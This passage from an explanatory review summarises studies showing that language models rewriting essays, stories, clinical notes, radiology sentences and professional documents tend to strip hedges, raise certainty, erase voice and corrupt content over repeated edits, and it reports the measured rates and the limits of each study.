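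The prompt that asked only for grammar revisions is a better test of restraint, and the models changed the essays' meaning much less under it. Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far the essay moved. Without the expert's feedback, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.24 on average under the "minimal" prompt and 0.05 under the grammar prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.35 and 0.04. The units have no everyday meaning, but the shift was about five to nine times larger under the "minimal" prompt. A small average shift does not rule out a serious error, such as the reversed conclusion in one of the grammar edits.

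### Personal narratives and a prompt to preserve voice

In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen tested whether a user can stop a model from removing an author's voice. He gave 300 personal narratives, averaging 244 words each, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rewrote each narrative under three prompts, for 2,700 rewrites in all. In one prompt he asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, in another he asked it only to rewrite the story, and in the third he asked it to improve the story while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

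On average, the models shifted the 13 measures of style in the same direction, though not in every rewrite. When asked to improve the text, they used 31 percent fewer contractions and 9 percent fewer first-person pronouns, and they used longer words and more frequent commas. The pattern was almost the same when the prompt asked only for a rewrite.

The voice-preserving prompt reduced the average size of the changes by 32 percent. It roughly halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes.

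Claude still made some additions even when told to preserve the author's voice. One author had written about scrolling through a chat server and worrying about a stranger. Claude's rewrite said that this happened "one evening" and that "something inside me shifted". The second phrase is merely literary, but the first adds a time of day that the author never gave, which would be a factual error in an incident report.

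Some changes affect how the narrator knows things. When the prompt asked for improvement, the rewrites had fewer clauses that describe actions and perceptions, such as "I saw" and "I walked", and fewer words that state a cause, such as "because". They also had more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" or "I now realize". When the prompt asked for the author's voice, the drop in action and perception clauses almost disappeared, but the rewrites still lost causal words and added hindsight.

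### Professional editors and business letters

A model shouldn't be blamed for changes that any good editor would make. Janssen and colleagues had three Dutch editors, each with more than 20 years' experience, revise four business letters, and had ChatGPT revise the same letters in late 2023 or early 2024. The editors' only instruction was to turn each text into a good letter or email. ChatGPT received three prompts. One asked only for a reader-friendly text, one asked for the B1 (intermediate) level of the European language scale, and one listed eight steps modelled on how the editors worked.

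The editors made the letters more personal, raising the average score for personal pronouns on a Dutch readability tool from 106 to 135. ChatGPT's versions scored 96 when the prompt asked for a reader-friendly text and 142 when it asked for B1-level text. With only four letters, the drop from 106 to 96 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the reader-friendly prompt removed pronouns. But the difference between 96 and 135 was statistically significant, and the B1 result shows that even this old model could add pronouns when it had a clear target.

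The plain request also produced content errors. One letter told employers to apply for a maternity benefit between four and two weeks before an employee's leave. ChatGPT turned this window into two contradictory deadlines. It also omitted the rule that certain sick days count against the leave, and it congratulated the employer on the "expansion" of the team. Janssen and colleagues also found factual errors in the versions from the eight-step prompt, but none in those from the editors or the B1 prompt.

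The editors look less faithful to the source when their versions are checked claim by claim. The original maternity letter advised employers to agree with the employee when she would return and for how many hours. An editor called Ann cut this advice, while ChatGPT's reader-friendly version kept it. Ann also cut the explanation that an employee might stop work early because of pregnancy-related complaints. Janssen and colleagues nevertheless describe her revision as preserving the original content. They were judging whether the letter worked for its readers, and her cuts may be improvements by that standard.

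Both the editors and ChatGPT changed the content, but an editor can explain a cut and ask about it first. One of the three editors, Hank, said that in a real job he would have asked the client whether to send the letter at all. In the experiment there was no client to ask, which took away one of the editors' main advantages.

### First person in professional reports

The percentages from essays, stories and letters probably don't transfer to reports. A student who writes "I think self-driving cars are unsafe" can lose "I think" without much harm, because readers know whose essay it is. The narrator of a personal story is normally its only witness. But a report often draws on several people, and its pronouns and names show who saw what. If a rewrite changes "I saw the valve open" or "J told me the valve was open" to "the valve was open", readers can no longer tell whether the writer saw this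 or heard it from J.

Many reports also contain few pronouns, and the pump note contains none. "No leak seen from walkway" doesn't say who looked. A model that expands it to "I saw no leak from the walkway" assumes that the author did. "No leak was visible from the walkway" avoids that assumption and still limits the claim to what could be seen from there. "There was no leak" removes that limit, but a pronoun count would miss the difference between these last two versions. Attribution can also go wrong when every pronoun survives, as when a psychiatric rewrite described a patient's difficulty as her father's.

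The direction of the changes is more likely to transfer to professional reports. In van Nuenen's study, the models removed the most contractions from speech transcripts and slightly increased them in texts that were already formal, which suggests that they pull different texts towards a common style. A hurried incident note resembles speech more than a formal inspection report does, so it would probably change more. This is an inference, since the study didn't test professional reports.

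Adding hindsight would be especially damaging because investigators need to know what an operator understood at the time. A rewrite that adds "I now realize the seal was failing" invents both a conclusion and the moment the operator reached it. Removing "because" also matters, since it can erase the only record of why the author took an action.

Specific instructions may protect these details better than a general request to preserve the author's voice. On the Ariane reports, listing the errors to fix reduced Llama 3's character error rate from 0.35 to 0.06. A similar prompt might tell the model to keep every statement of who saw, heard or did something, and from where. None of these studies tested such a prompt, and the invented ages in the patient vignettes suggest that listing facts to keep can also lead a model to make up missing ones.

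## Resolving ambiguity and raising certainty

When a model cleans up a report, it can remove the writer's expressions of doubt along with the typing errors. The pump operator wrote "prob", "abt" and a question mark because some things were still uncertain at the end of the shift. If a model treats these marks as untidy writing, its version will be clearer but will express more certainty than the operator had.

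### Four things a rewrite can flatten

A passage is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct readings. It is *vague* if it has one reading without a sharp boundary, such as a rough measurement. *Hedging* shows how sure the author is, and *silence* means the source contains nothing on the point. The table shows an example of each in the pump note. The flattened version in the last row is invented, and the others come from the 47-word rewrite.

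| What the source leaves open | Source | Flattened | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Ck bearing nxt shift?" | "The bearing should be checked on the next shift." | "Check bearing next shift?" |
| Vagueness | "Press abt 6 bar" | "The pressure was 6 bar" | "The pressure was about 6 bar" |
| Hedging | "Op J thinks prob seal" | "because of a seal failure" | "Operator J thinks the seal was probably the cause" |
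| Silence | No mention of injuries | "Nobody reported any injuries." | No mention of injuries |

The question mark is ambiguous. The operator might be asking whether the bearing needs checking at all, or might be sure that it does and be asking whether the check can wait. In the second case, someone should perhaps look at the bearing now. The two readings lead to different actions and nothing else in the note shows which is right, so a careful editor would ask the operator. An editor who can't reach the operator should keep the question mark.

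A model can resolve most ambiguities from context, without asking the writer. For example, "tripped" can't mean "stumbled" when the subject is a pump. Words that express a judgement are harder to resolve. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses the risks of having models interpret open-textured, value-laden terms, which are common in case notes. A social worker who calls a home "unsuitable" may mean that it is damp or that it is dangerous, and a model that picks one meaning is making the assessment itself.

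*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tests for changes in vagueness by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. If an editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but contradicts the rewrite. The change from "abt 6 bar" to "6 bar" is milder, because many readers read a round number as approximate. An editor would ask for the exact pressure only if a reader needed it and the operator could still look it up.

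An editor seldom has to ask about a hedge, only keep it, because "prob" already shows how sure J was. Asking J whether it was the seal might even produce a firmer answer than the evidence supports.

A rewrite can easily turn an omission in the source into a denial. "Nobody reported any injuries" is consistent with the pump note, which doesn't mention injuries, but a reader will assume that someone checked. An editor should ask about injuries if the incident form requires an answer and otherwise leave the subject out. The rewrite's "there was no leak" also goes beyond the note, which doesn't cover the far side of the casing.

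### Two psychiatric notes

In a patient-friendly rewrite of a psychiatric note, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the assessment "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". The rewrite is narrower than the source because it mentions only suicidal thoughts. It is also less certain, because "No suicidality" is a psychiatrist's conclusion, while "does not express" describes only what the patient said, and a patient can have suicidal thoughts without mentioning them. Rewriting can therefore lower certainty as well as raise it. A colleague who read this version might repeat an assessment that the psychiatrist had already made.

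The second note describes a patient whose depression had increased over the year. It ends with "sleeps [feels like it, doesn't look at the clock]". Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues take the bracket to mean that the patient feels she sleeps well enough but can't say for how long because she doesn't check the time. The rewrite changes this to "She sleeps but feels like she doesn't", and gives as the reason that she "avoids looking at the clock". This turns a limit on what the patient knew into a symptom, and a reader might suspect a sleep disorder that the note does not establish.

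In its rewrite, the model took "feels like it" to mean the opposite of sleeping, added a causal link between the two remarks in the bracket, and turned "doesn't look" into "avoids looking", which suggests a motive. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues consider the original clear, but the English version can arguably also mean that the patient sleeps whenever she feels like it and ignores the clock. The German original may have been clearer. An editor with only the English text should ask the psychiatrist which meaning was intended, since one describes adequate sleep and the other an irregular routine.

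### How to measure a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, provide the most detailed measurements of certainty shifts in rewriting. They start from a score for how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, and define

certainty difference = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

A positive difference means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. To use invented numbers, if the source "the seal probably failed" scored 0.7 and the rewrite "the seal failed" scored 1, the difference would be +0.3. The *distortion rate* is the share of source and rewrite pairs with a nonzero difference.

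Nobody can give a sentence an exact score, such as 0.7, just by reading it, so the researchers estimated the difference by comparing the two texts directly. They gave both texts to a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, without saying which was the source. The judge had to reason about each text and then choose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". The researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the texts the second time. If the judge picked the same text both times but with different strength, they used the weaker answer. If it picked opposite texts, they recorded a tie.

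Comparing texts in pairs solved a problem with older classifiers, which score each text alone and give too many high scores. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" in one finding raised a classifier's score only from 0.997 to 0.999.

Belem and colleagues also tested an early version of the judge on sentences with planted changes. It detected 99 of 100 reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. But among 100 pairs that were meant to sound equally certain, it flagged nine increases and four decreases. Some of those pairs may have differed slightly. Still, a false alarm rate near 13 percent would matter for the lowest distortion rates in the study, though it could not account for the highest.

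129 US adults with university degrees each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, well below the 0.64 that the psychiatrists reached when they coded errors. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the judge with the average human rating. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with this average, while individual annotators had a mean correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others.

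The judge is therefore about as good as a typical annotator, which is a modest standard when annotators disagree this much. Its rating of any one pair is unreliable. An average over hundreds of pairs is more trustworthy because random errors tend to cancel out, though any consistent bias would remain. The annotators also rated only scientific findings, so the validation doesn't establish that the judge would rate radiology reports as a radiologist would.

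### Results for findings and radiology sentences

Belem and colleagues used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers, averaging 29 words, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording, so the results are not an estimate of how often certainty would change in ordinary reports.

Five models paraphrased the scientific findings and also rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would. The same models paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients. The table gives the distortion rate for each task. The last two columns give the ratio of times a model raised certainty to times it lowered it.

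| Model | Average | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Raised per lowered, findings | Raised per lowered, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0% | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5% | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
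| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences.

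The news task had the highest rates. One paper reported that its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can regrow tissue in amputation wounds. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it with "scientists have discovered". But the news format can't be the only cause, because plain paraphrasing had similar effects. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "may be strongest" to "is strongest".

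A text that sounds very certain or very doubtful has more room to move toward the middle than away from it. This alone would make rewrites of doubtful sentences sound more certain. To check whether it explained the imbalance, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Four of the five models raised certainty in 50 to 75 percent of the doubtful findings and lowered it in 20 to 50 percent of the confident ones. Claude and Gemini also raised certainty in about 20 percent of the confident findings, in one case changing "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

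The X-ray sentences had lower rates. Belem and colleagues suggest this is because models learn general scientific claims in training but have no prior information about a particular patient. The prompts may be a simpler explanation. The prompt for paraphrasing findings included a rule against copying phrases from the source, so the models had to replace "may" or "suggests". The X-ray paraphrasing prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt required the models to preserve all clinical information.

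The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a change. They include every pair in which the judge found one text even slightly more certain than the other. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge placed at the "clearly" end of the scale, the distortion rate for news fell from 44–75 percent to 4.3–15.6 percent, so most of the shifts were small. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

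Small shifts can still matter in a professional report. In one X-ray report, the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. The rewrite changes this to "The heart is a normal size". A patient would probably see no difference, but a cardiologist comparing the scan with a later one might.

### Larger models and whole documents

The five main models are small or fairly old, so Belem and colleagues also tested some larger ones on two of the tasks. On news, Claude Opus 4.7 had a distortion rate of 55.7 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version, with 46.1 percent against 44.3, but its changes went in a different direction. It raised certainty in 15.1 percent of news rewrites, so it lowered certainty in about 31 percent. On the X-ray paraphrases, it raised certainty in 16.2 percent and lowered it in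 about 3 percent.

A larger model may therefore still shift the certainty of claims, and may do so differently in different kinds of text. All of these models predate the autumn 2026 releases.

The rates were much lower when the models worked on whole documents, which is closer to rewriting a report. In 500 academic abstracts, 15.0 to 24.8 percent of claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports, only 2.0 to 5.0 percent of sentences changed. These reports contain many plain descriptions with no hedge to remove, while half of the single sentences had been picked for their uncertainty. The document results also depend on the judge first matching claims between the two texts, a step that no independent annotators have validated.

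### Decoding and instructions

In the main experiment, the models sampled from the likely next tokens. Belem and colleagues also tried *greedy decoding*, in which a model always picks the most likely token. People often choose this setting for careful work because it makes the output more repeatable. Greedy decoding increased distortion of the scientific findings by 9 to 20 percent, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made the findings sound more certain. This may be because the confident wording is usually the model's most likely continuation, while sampling occasionally selects a hedged one.

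Instructions helped more. The researchers added three short sentences to the prompts for scientific findings, one after another, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news.

Only the request to preserve certainty removed the lean towards confidence, leaving increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This helps someone who studies thousands of rewrites more than someone who reads one, since about 40 percent still differed from their source. A fitter could still order the wrong part because of an overconfident note, even if a note about another pump was overcautious.

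A longer list of instructions may not be enough either. Kaliutau asked a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, to reword passages while retaining "all factual propositions and qualifications". A review of 24 of the rewrites found that 20 had a possible change of meaning besides the one Kaliutau had planted. Model judges can miss such changes too, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that the rewrite kept the qualifiers.

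### Comparison with human journalists

People also strengthen claims when they rewrite them. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that news media inflate around 30 percent of scientific findings. Kaliutau cites a study of health news by Sumner and colleagues, in which 81 percent of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18 percent when it had not. Much of the exaggeration apparently came from the press releases.

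Belem and colleagues also applied the same judge to the human-written news sentences that accompanied the findings in the main experiment. The distortion rate was 23.9 percent, roughly half the lowest rate among the five models on the news task, so the models were probably not just reproducing the average habits of science journalists.

However, the comparison between journalists and models is unmatched, as Belem and colleagues acknowledge. The journalists had not received the models' instructions, and they may have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors. The selection of findings may also have favored the journalists. The researchers kept a finding only if annotators had scored it and its news version as closely matched in information. A badly exaggerated news sentence would probably have scored lower and been excluded, but the models' rewrites were not filtered this way.

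Even a fair comparison with journalists would not justify these changes when a model rewrites an ordinary report. A journalist is free to choose an angle, but someone who asks for a clearer version of an incident note wants the same content in clearer words.

### Shorter text and lost hedges

Hedges take up words, so a model that shortens a sentence may drop them to save space. Belem and colleagues found some support for this, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But the effect of the news task remained when they controlled for length. In the news task, several models still raised certainty in 45 to 55 percent of rewrites that were within one word of the source's length, about the same share as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did across rewrites of all lengths.

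Radiology reports can lose hedges when a language model rewrites them, even if they get longer. Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports that averaged 41 words. Of the original reports, 94 contained hedges that a program could detect.

| Task | Average length compared with the source | Average loss of hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the patient's record | 0.68 times | 43.7% |
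| Rewrite in a standard clinical format | 4.6 times | 32.3% |
| Rewrite as a teaching case | 3.7 times | 26.4% |

The summaries lost the most hedges, such as "possibly", so limited space is part of the reason. But the model also dropped many hedges from a report it expanded to more than four times its original length, where it had room to keep them.

In both of the longer kinds of rewrite, at least half of the hedged reports kept all their hedges, so the others must have lost most of theirs to produce these averages. Someone who checks only one or two rewrites could easily miss the problem.

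Ansari's program probably overstates the loss, because it counts hedges from a fixed list. The list includes "probably" but not "likely", so a rewrite that replaces "probably" with "likely" appears to have lost a hedge. The score for each report also can't fall below zero, so extra hedges in one rewrite don't offset losses in another.

### Hospital documents and other fields

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, report much higher rates for a wider range of hospital text. Their benchmark has 1,200 documents, including discharge summaries and radiology and pathology reports. A program assigned each of 9,184 medical terms in these documents one of five certainty levels, such as "probable", "possible" or "certain absent". Three models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

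When the models kept a term, they kept its level of certainty in only 34 to 39 percent of cases in the patient versions and 43 to 46 percent in the summaries. The most common change was to a definite statement, in 38 to 45 percent of cases, while the models added doubt in about 2 percent or less. Instructing them to preserve hedged statements raised the share of terms with an unchanged level of certainty to between 43 and 48 percent for patients and between 56 and 63 percent for clinicians.

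More than a third of the labelled terms were confident denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these rates do not describe hedges alone. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the labels and found 82 percent accurate.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies, and its results varied widely with the method. Du and colleagues found that in patient-friendly rewriting, it did not keep the level of certainty for 66 percent of the terms that survived the rewrite. Belem and colleagues found a change in certainty in 20.1 percent of simplified X-ray sentences, and in 3.4 percent of sentences when the model worked on whole findings sections. The first study followed labelled terms through long, varied documents, while the second compared sentences, and their prompts differed. Neither study gives a rate that a hospital could apply to its own notes, but in both, the model made hospital text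 more certain far more often than it made it less certain.

There is less evidence from outside science and medicine. Kaliutau cites *Epistemic Erosion* (Nnamdi and colleagues, 2026) as finding that model summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in legal text as well as clinical and scientific text. The pump note fits the description in the paper's subtitle, "an error class beyond hallucination". "Because of a seal failure" introduces no new part or event, so a check for invented facts could miss the change.

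A rewrite can also make a claim too strong by dropping a limit on where it applies. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* describes an analysis of almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers. The summaries were much more likely to overgeneralise the results than the papers' authors or expert reviewers were, partly because they omitted qualifiers. A trial in one group of patients can then read like advice for everyone. A plant report would have the same problem if "P-2 trips when the tank is low" became "P-2 trips".

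### Possible causes

Failure to recognise a hedge seems to be only a small part of the problem. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort single phrases from their benchmark into five levels of certainty, it chose the right level 78.4 percent of the time, although it had trouble telling "possible" from the levels next to it. When the same model rewrote documents for patients without a special instruction, it kept the level of certainty for only 39 percent of the terms that remained in the text.

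Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they were trained to accept and weaken the others. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed the scientific claims, compared the answers with the changes in its rewrites, and found no meaningful correlation.

Preference training is a plausible cause of raised certainty, since reward models have scored unhedged answers above hedged ones even when both were wrong. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference for confident wording appeared after such training. That work studied answers to questions, so it doesn't establish what happens in rewriting. Training also can't have the same effect on every model and text, because Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences, and GPT-5.4 did the same when it wrote news.

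## What repeated rewriting does to a document

A report often goes through a chat model more than once. For example, an operator has a model tidy a note, a supervisor pastes the result into a new chat to get two lines for the weekly summary, and a safety officer later asks for a version for management. The model usually receives only the latest version, so it can't restore a hedge that an earlier rewrite removed, except by guessing, and it treats anything an earlier rewrite added as part of the source.

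The 47-word version of the pump note ended with a lesson about regular seal maintenance. Someone condensing that version might write, "P-2 tripped at 14:10 after a seal failure. Seal maintenance needs to be more regular." This looks like a slightly loose summary of the 47-word version, but it criticises a maintenance schedule that the operator's note never mentioned, because of a fault that nobody has confirmed. If everyone in the chain checks only against the version they received, every step can pass and the last text can still be badly wrong. Measuring how far the text has drifted requires comparing the last version with the original source.

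### Changes that settle and changes that accumulate

Some changes happen mostly on the first pass. If a model expands contractions, few will be left for the second pass. Length should settle too, if the convergence formula also holds for text that a model has already rewritten. With the constants from the earlier example, a 50-word note would grow to 90 words, then to about 126 and 154, approaching the break-even length of about 200.

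Other changes accumulate, because each pass can damage content that earlier passes left intact. If each pass keeps a share r of the remaining content, n passes keep r^n of the original. For example, ten passes that each keep 95 percent leave about 60 percent of the original.

Belem and colleagues found both patterns when they had five models paraphrase single sentences and then their own paraphrases, for up to five rounds. They compared the certainty of each version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the shifts appeared in the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept growing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat and was below 15 percent for every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

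The growth was slower than simple compounding. If each pass had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences not yet affected, the total after five passes would have been 67 percent.

The contrast may arise partly because the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words in the radiology text and 1.54 in the scientific text. The prompt for scientific findings banned copying phrases, which may also contribute to the contrast because a model would have to replace most hedges in the first pass. A hedge in an X-ray sentence could stay unchanged in one pass and disappear in a later one.

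Belem and colleagues also describe two studies from 2025. Perez and colleagues tracked toxicity, sentiment and length through repeated paraphrasing, and Mohamed and colleagues tracked facts and meaning through repeated translation. In tasks that tightly constrained the content, lower temperatures reduced those kinds of distortion, whereas greedy decoding made shifts in certainty more common.

### Twenty edits in 52 professions

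*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on longer chains, using whole documents. Its benchmark, released in April 2026, contains 310 real documents or sets of files, each between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and recipes.

After 20 edits, there is normally no correct version to compare the result with. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by writing instructions in pairs, with the second reversing the first. In one pair, a model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, without access to the first, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs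 of instructions, so some pairs were used more than once. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits didn't require.

For each domain, a program breaks the final document into parts and compares them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40 percent of the score, the steps for 40 percent and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing the 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

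The table shows six of the 19 models, with scores out of 100. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more, which Laban and colleagues call a critical failure.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
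| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models ended with an average score of about 75. The finding that they corrupted 25 percent of document content is based on this 25-point loss. The score is weighted, so the finding doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50 points.

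A short test would have misranked some models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

### Why an even rate of loss misleads

If every step kept the same share of the document, a 25 percent loss over 20 steps would mean that each step kept about 98.6 percent, because 0.986^20 is about 0.75. A user might conclude that each edit loses only 1.4 percent of the document, too little to worry about.

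Even the average scores don't fall by a constant percentage at each interaction. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first two interactions and 0.6 in its last two. Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits. Retaining 98.6 percent at each interaction would have left about 24 percent of the content, but GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7.

The decline is even less gradual in individual runs. In many round trips the document came back almost perfect, and in a few it lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These critical failures accounted for at least 80 percent of the total damage for every model. The published averages imply that the Claude Opus 4.6 runs with a critical failure lost more than 50 points to such failures, while smaller drops totaled only about 4 points per run.

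An average of 75 therefore describes few actual documents. About half of the Claude runs never had a critical failure, and many of the others ended with severe damage. Spot checks are risky because 86 percent of the Claude runs were still free of critical failures after the first round trip. A user who found the document in order then would have learned little about its state 18 interactions later.

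The damage was also harder to see in the better models. Laban and colleagues counted entries, such as ingredients or ledger lines, in 38 of the domains to separate missing from altered content. Missing content accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for the two Claude models. A user may notice that a document has become shorter after losing entries, but a document with altered entries can stay the same length.

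### Repeating one edit or varying them

Laban and colleagues ran a second experiment in which four GPT models followed the same pair of instructions in all ten round trips. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of about 87, compared with 67 when the instructions varied. For each model, nearly half of the loss under repetition came in the first round trip, compared with 16 to 28 percent when the instructions varied.

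So repeating a request mostly repeats the errors from the first time, while each new kind of request leads to new ones. That matches the levelling off in the scientific paraphrases, but not the X-ray sentences, which kept becoming more certain under the same request. A real report is more likely to get varied requests, since the supervisor wants it shorter, the safety officer wants it reordered, and a manager wants the jargon removed.

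Longer documents also degrade more. In a test on five domains, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions with 1,000-token documents and 59.9 with 10,000-token ones. A shift note or a psychiatric note is far shorter than 1,000 tokens, so it would probably degrade less than the benchmark's average document. But reports are mostly prose, and in single round trips GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on documents that resembled ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured ones. Python code held up best, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

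### Objections and replies

The four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did worse with them than without, by 6 points on average. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a commenter called simonw criticized the benchmark's test because its tools mainly read and wrote whole files, which is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Tools that let a model change only the relevant passage ought to protect the rest of the document, and simonw described commands for replacing or inserting a passage as essential for avoiding the risk of round-tripping.

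This objection is largely right. The models could have used Python to make targeted replacements, but GPT-5.4 ran code for only 45 percent of its edits and wrote out files for 49 percent. The experiment shows that basic tools didn't help these models, but not what a good editing program would do.

In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers reply to the wider discussion. They call the benchmark a stress test and say it does not measure a model's overall capability or user satisfaction. They add that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but do not quantify the reduction. They also put the loss for strong models at 19 to 34 percent, which is more informative than the single figure of 25 percent.

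The benchmark's choice of tasks is a bigger limitation for report rewriting. It leaves out instructions such as "improve the writing style" because they have no exact inverse. Splitting, merging and converting files can cause different errors than polishing a paragraph. The 25 percent figure is good evidence that damage can build up unnoticed over many edits, but it doesn't predict what ten rounds of polishing would do to an incident report.

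The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and there appears to be no published retest on the models released that autumn. Those models may do much better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months. The problem persisted in July, when *DocOps* (2026), a separate benchmark for agents that edit structured files, reported that performance fell substantially on longer tasks and on tasks that required preserving more of the files' structure.

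### Revising a report in response to feedback

In the benchmark, every session started without any memory of earlier ones. When a user stays in one chat, the earlier drafts remain in the model's input. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested this situation with five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents revised their own drafts rather than a person's, but the user still expected them to leave alone whatever the feedback didn't mention.

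A language model played the user. In one condition, it asked for a single correction or missing point. In another, it asked only for a change of format, such as bullet points or a short summary at the top. In a third, it only told the agent to reflect on the report and revise it. A model judge scored each draft against a list of points that experts thought a good report should cover, giving full, partial or no credit for each. The *break rate* is the share of points covered in the earlier draft that scored lower after the revision.

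| Agent | Break rate after one correction | After a format request | After a request to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research (mainly GPT-4.1 mini) | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents made about 90 percent of the corrections and format changes that the user asked for. But a single correction weakened or removed an average of 31 percent of the points already covered, and a format request, which should have left the content alone, weakened or removed 21 percent.

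Citations also got worse. After a format request, the share of cited claims in OpenAI's reports that were supported by their sources fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question set. When Perplexity's agent was asked to reflect, it returned a report with no citations 68 percent of the time.

The break rates probably overstate how much content was lost. A point that went from full to partial credit counts as broken, and some breaks could come from a judge scoring the same passage differently on two readings. Total coverage fell much less, by 1 to 16 points after format requests, partly because revisions could add new points while losing old ones. But an inconsistent judge is unlikely to explain this drop, since coverage fell for every agent on every set of questions after a format request. The models tested are now old.

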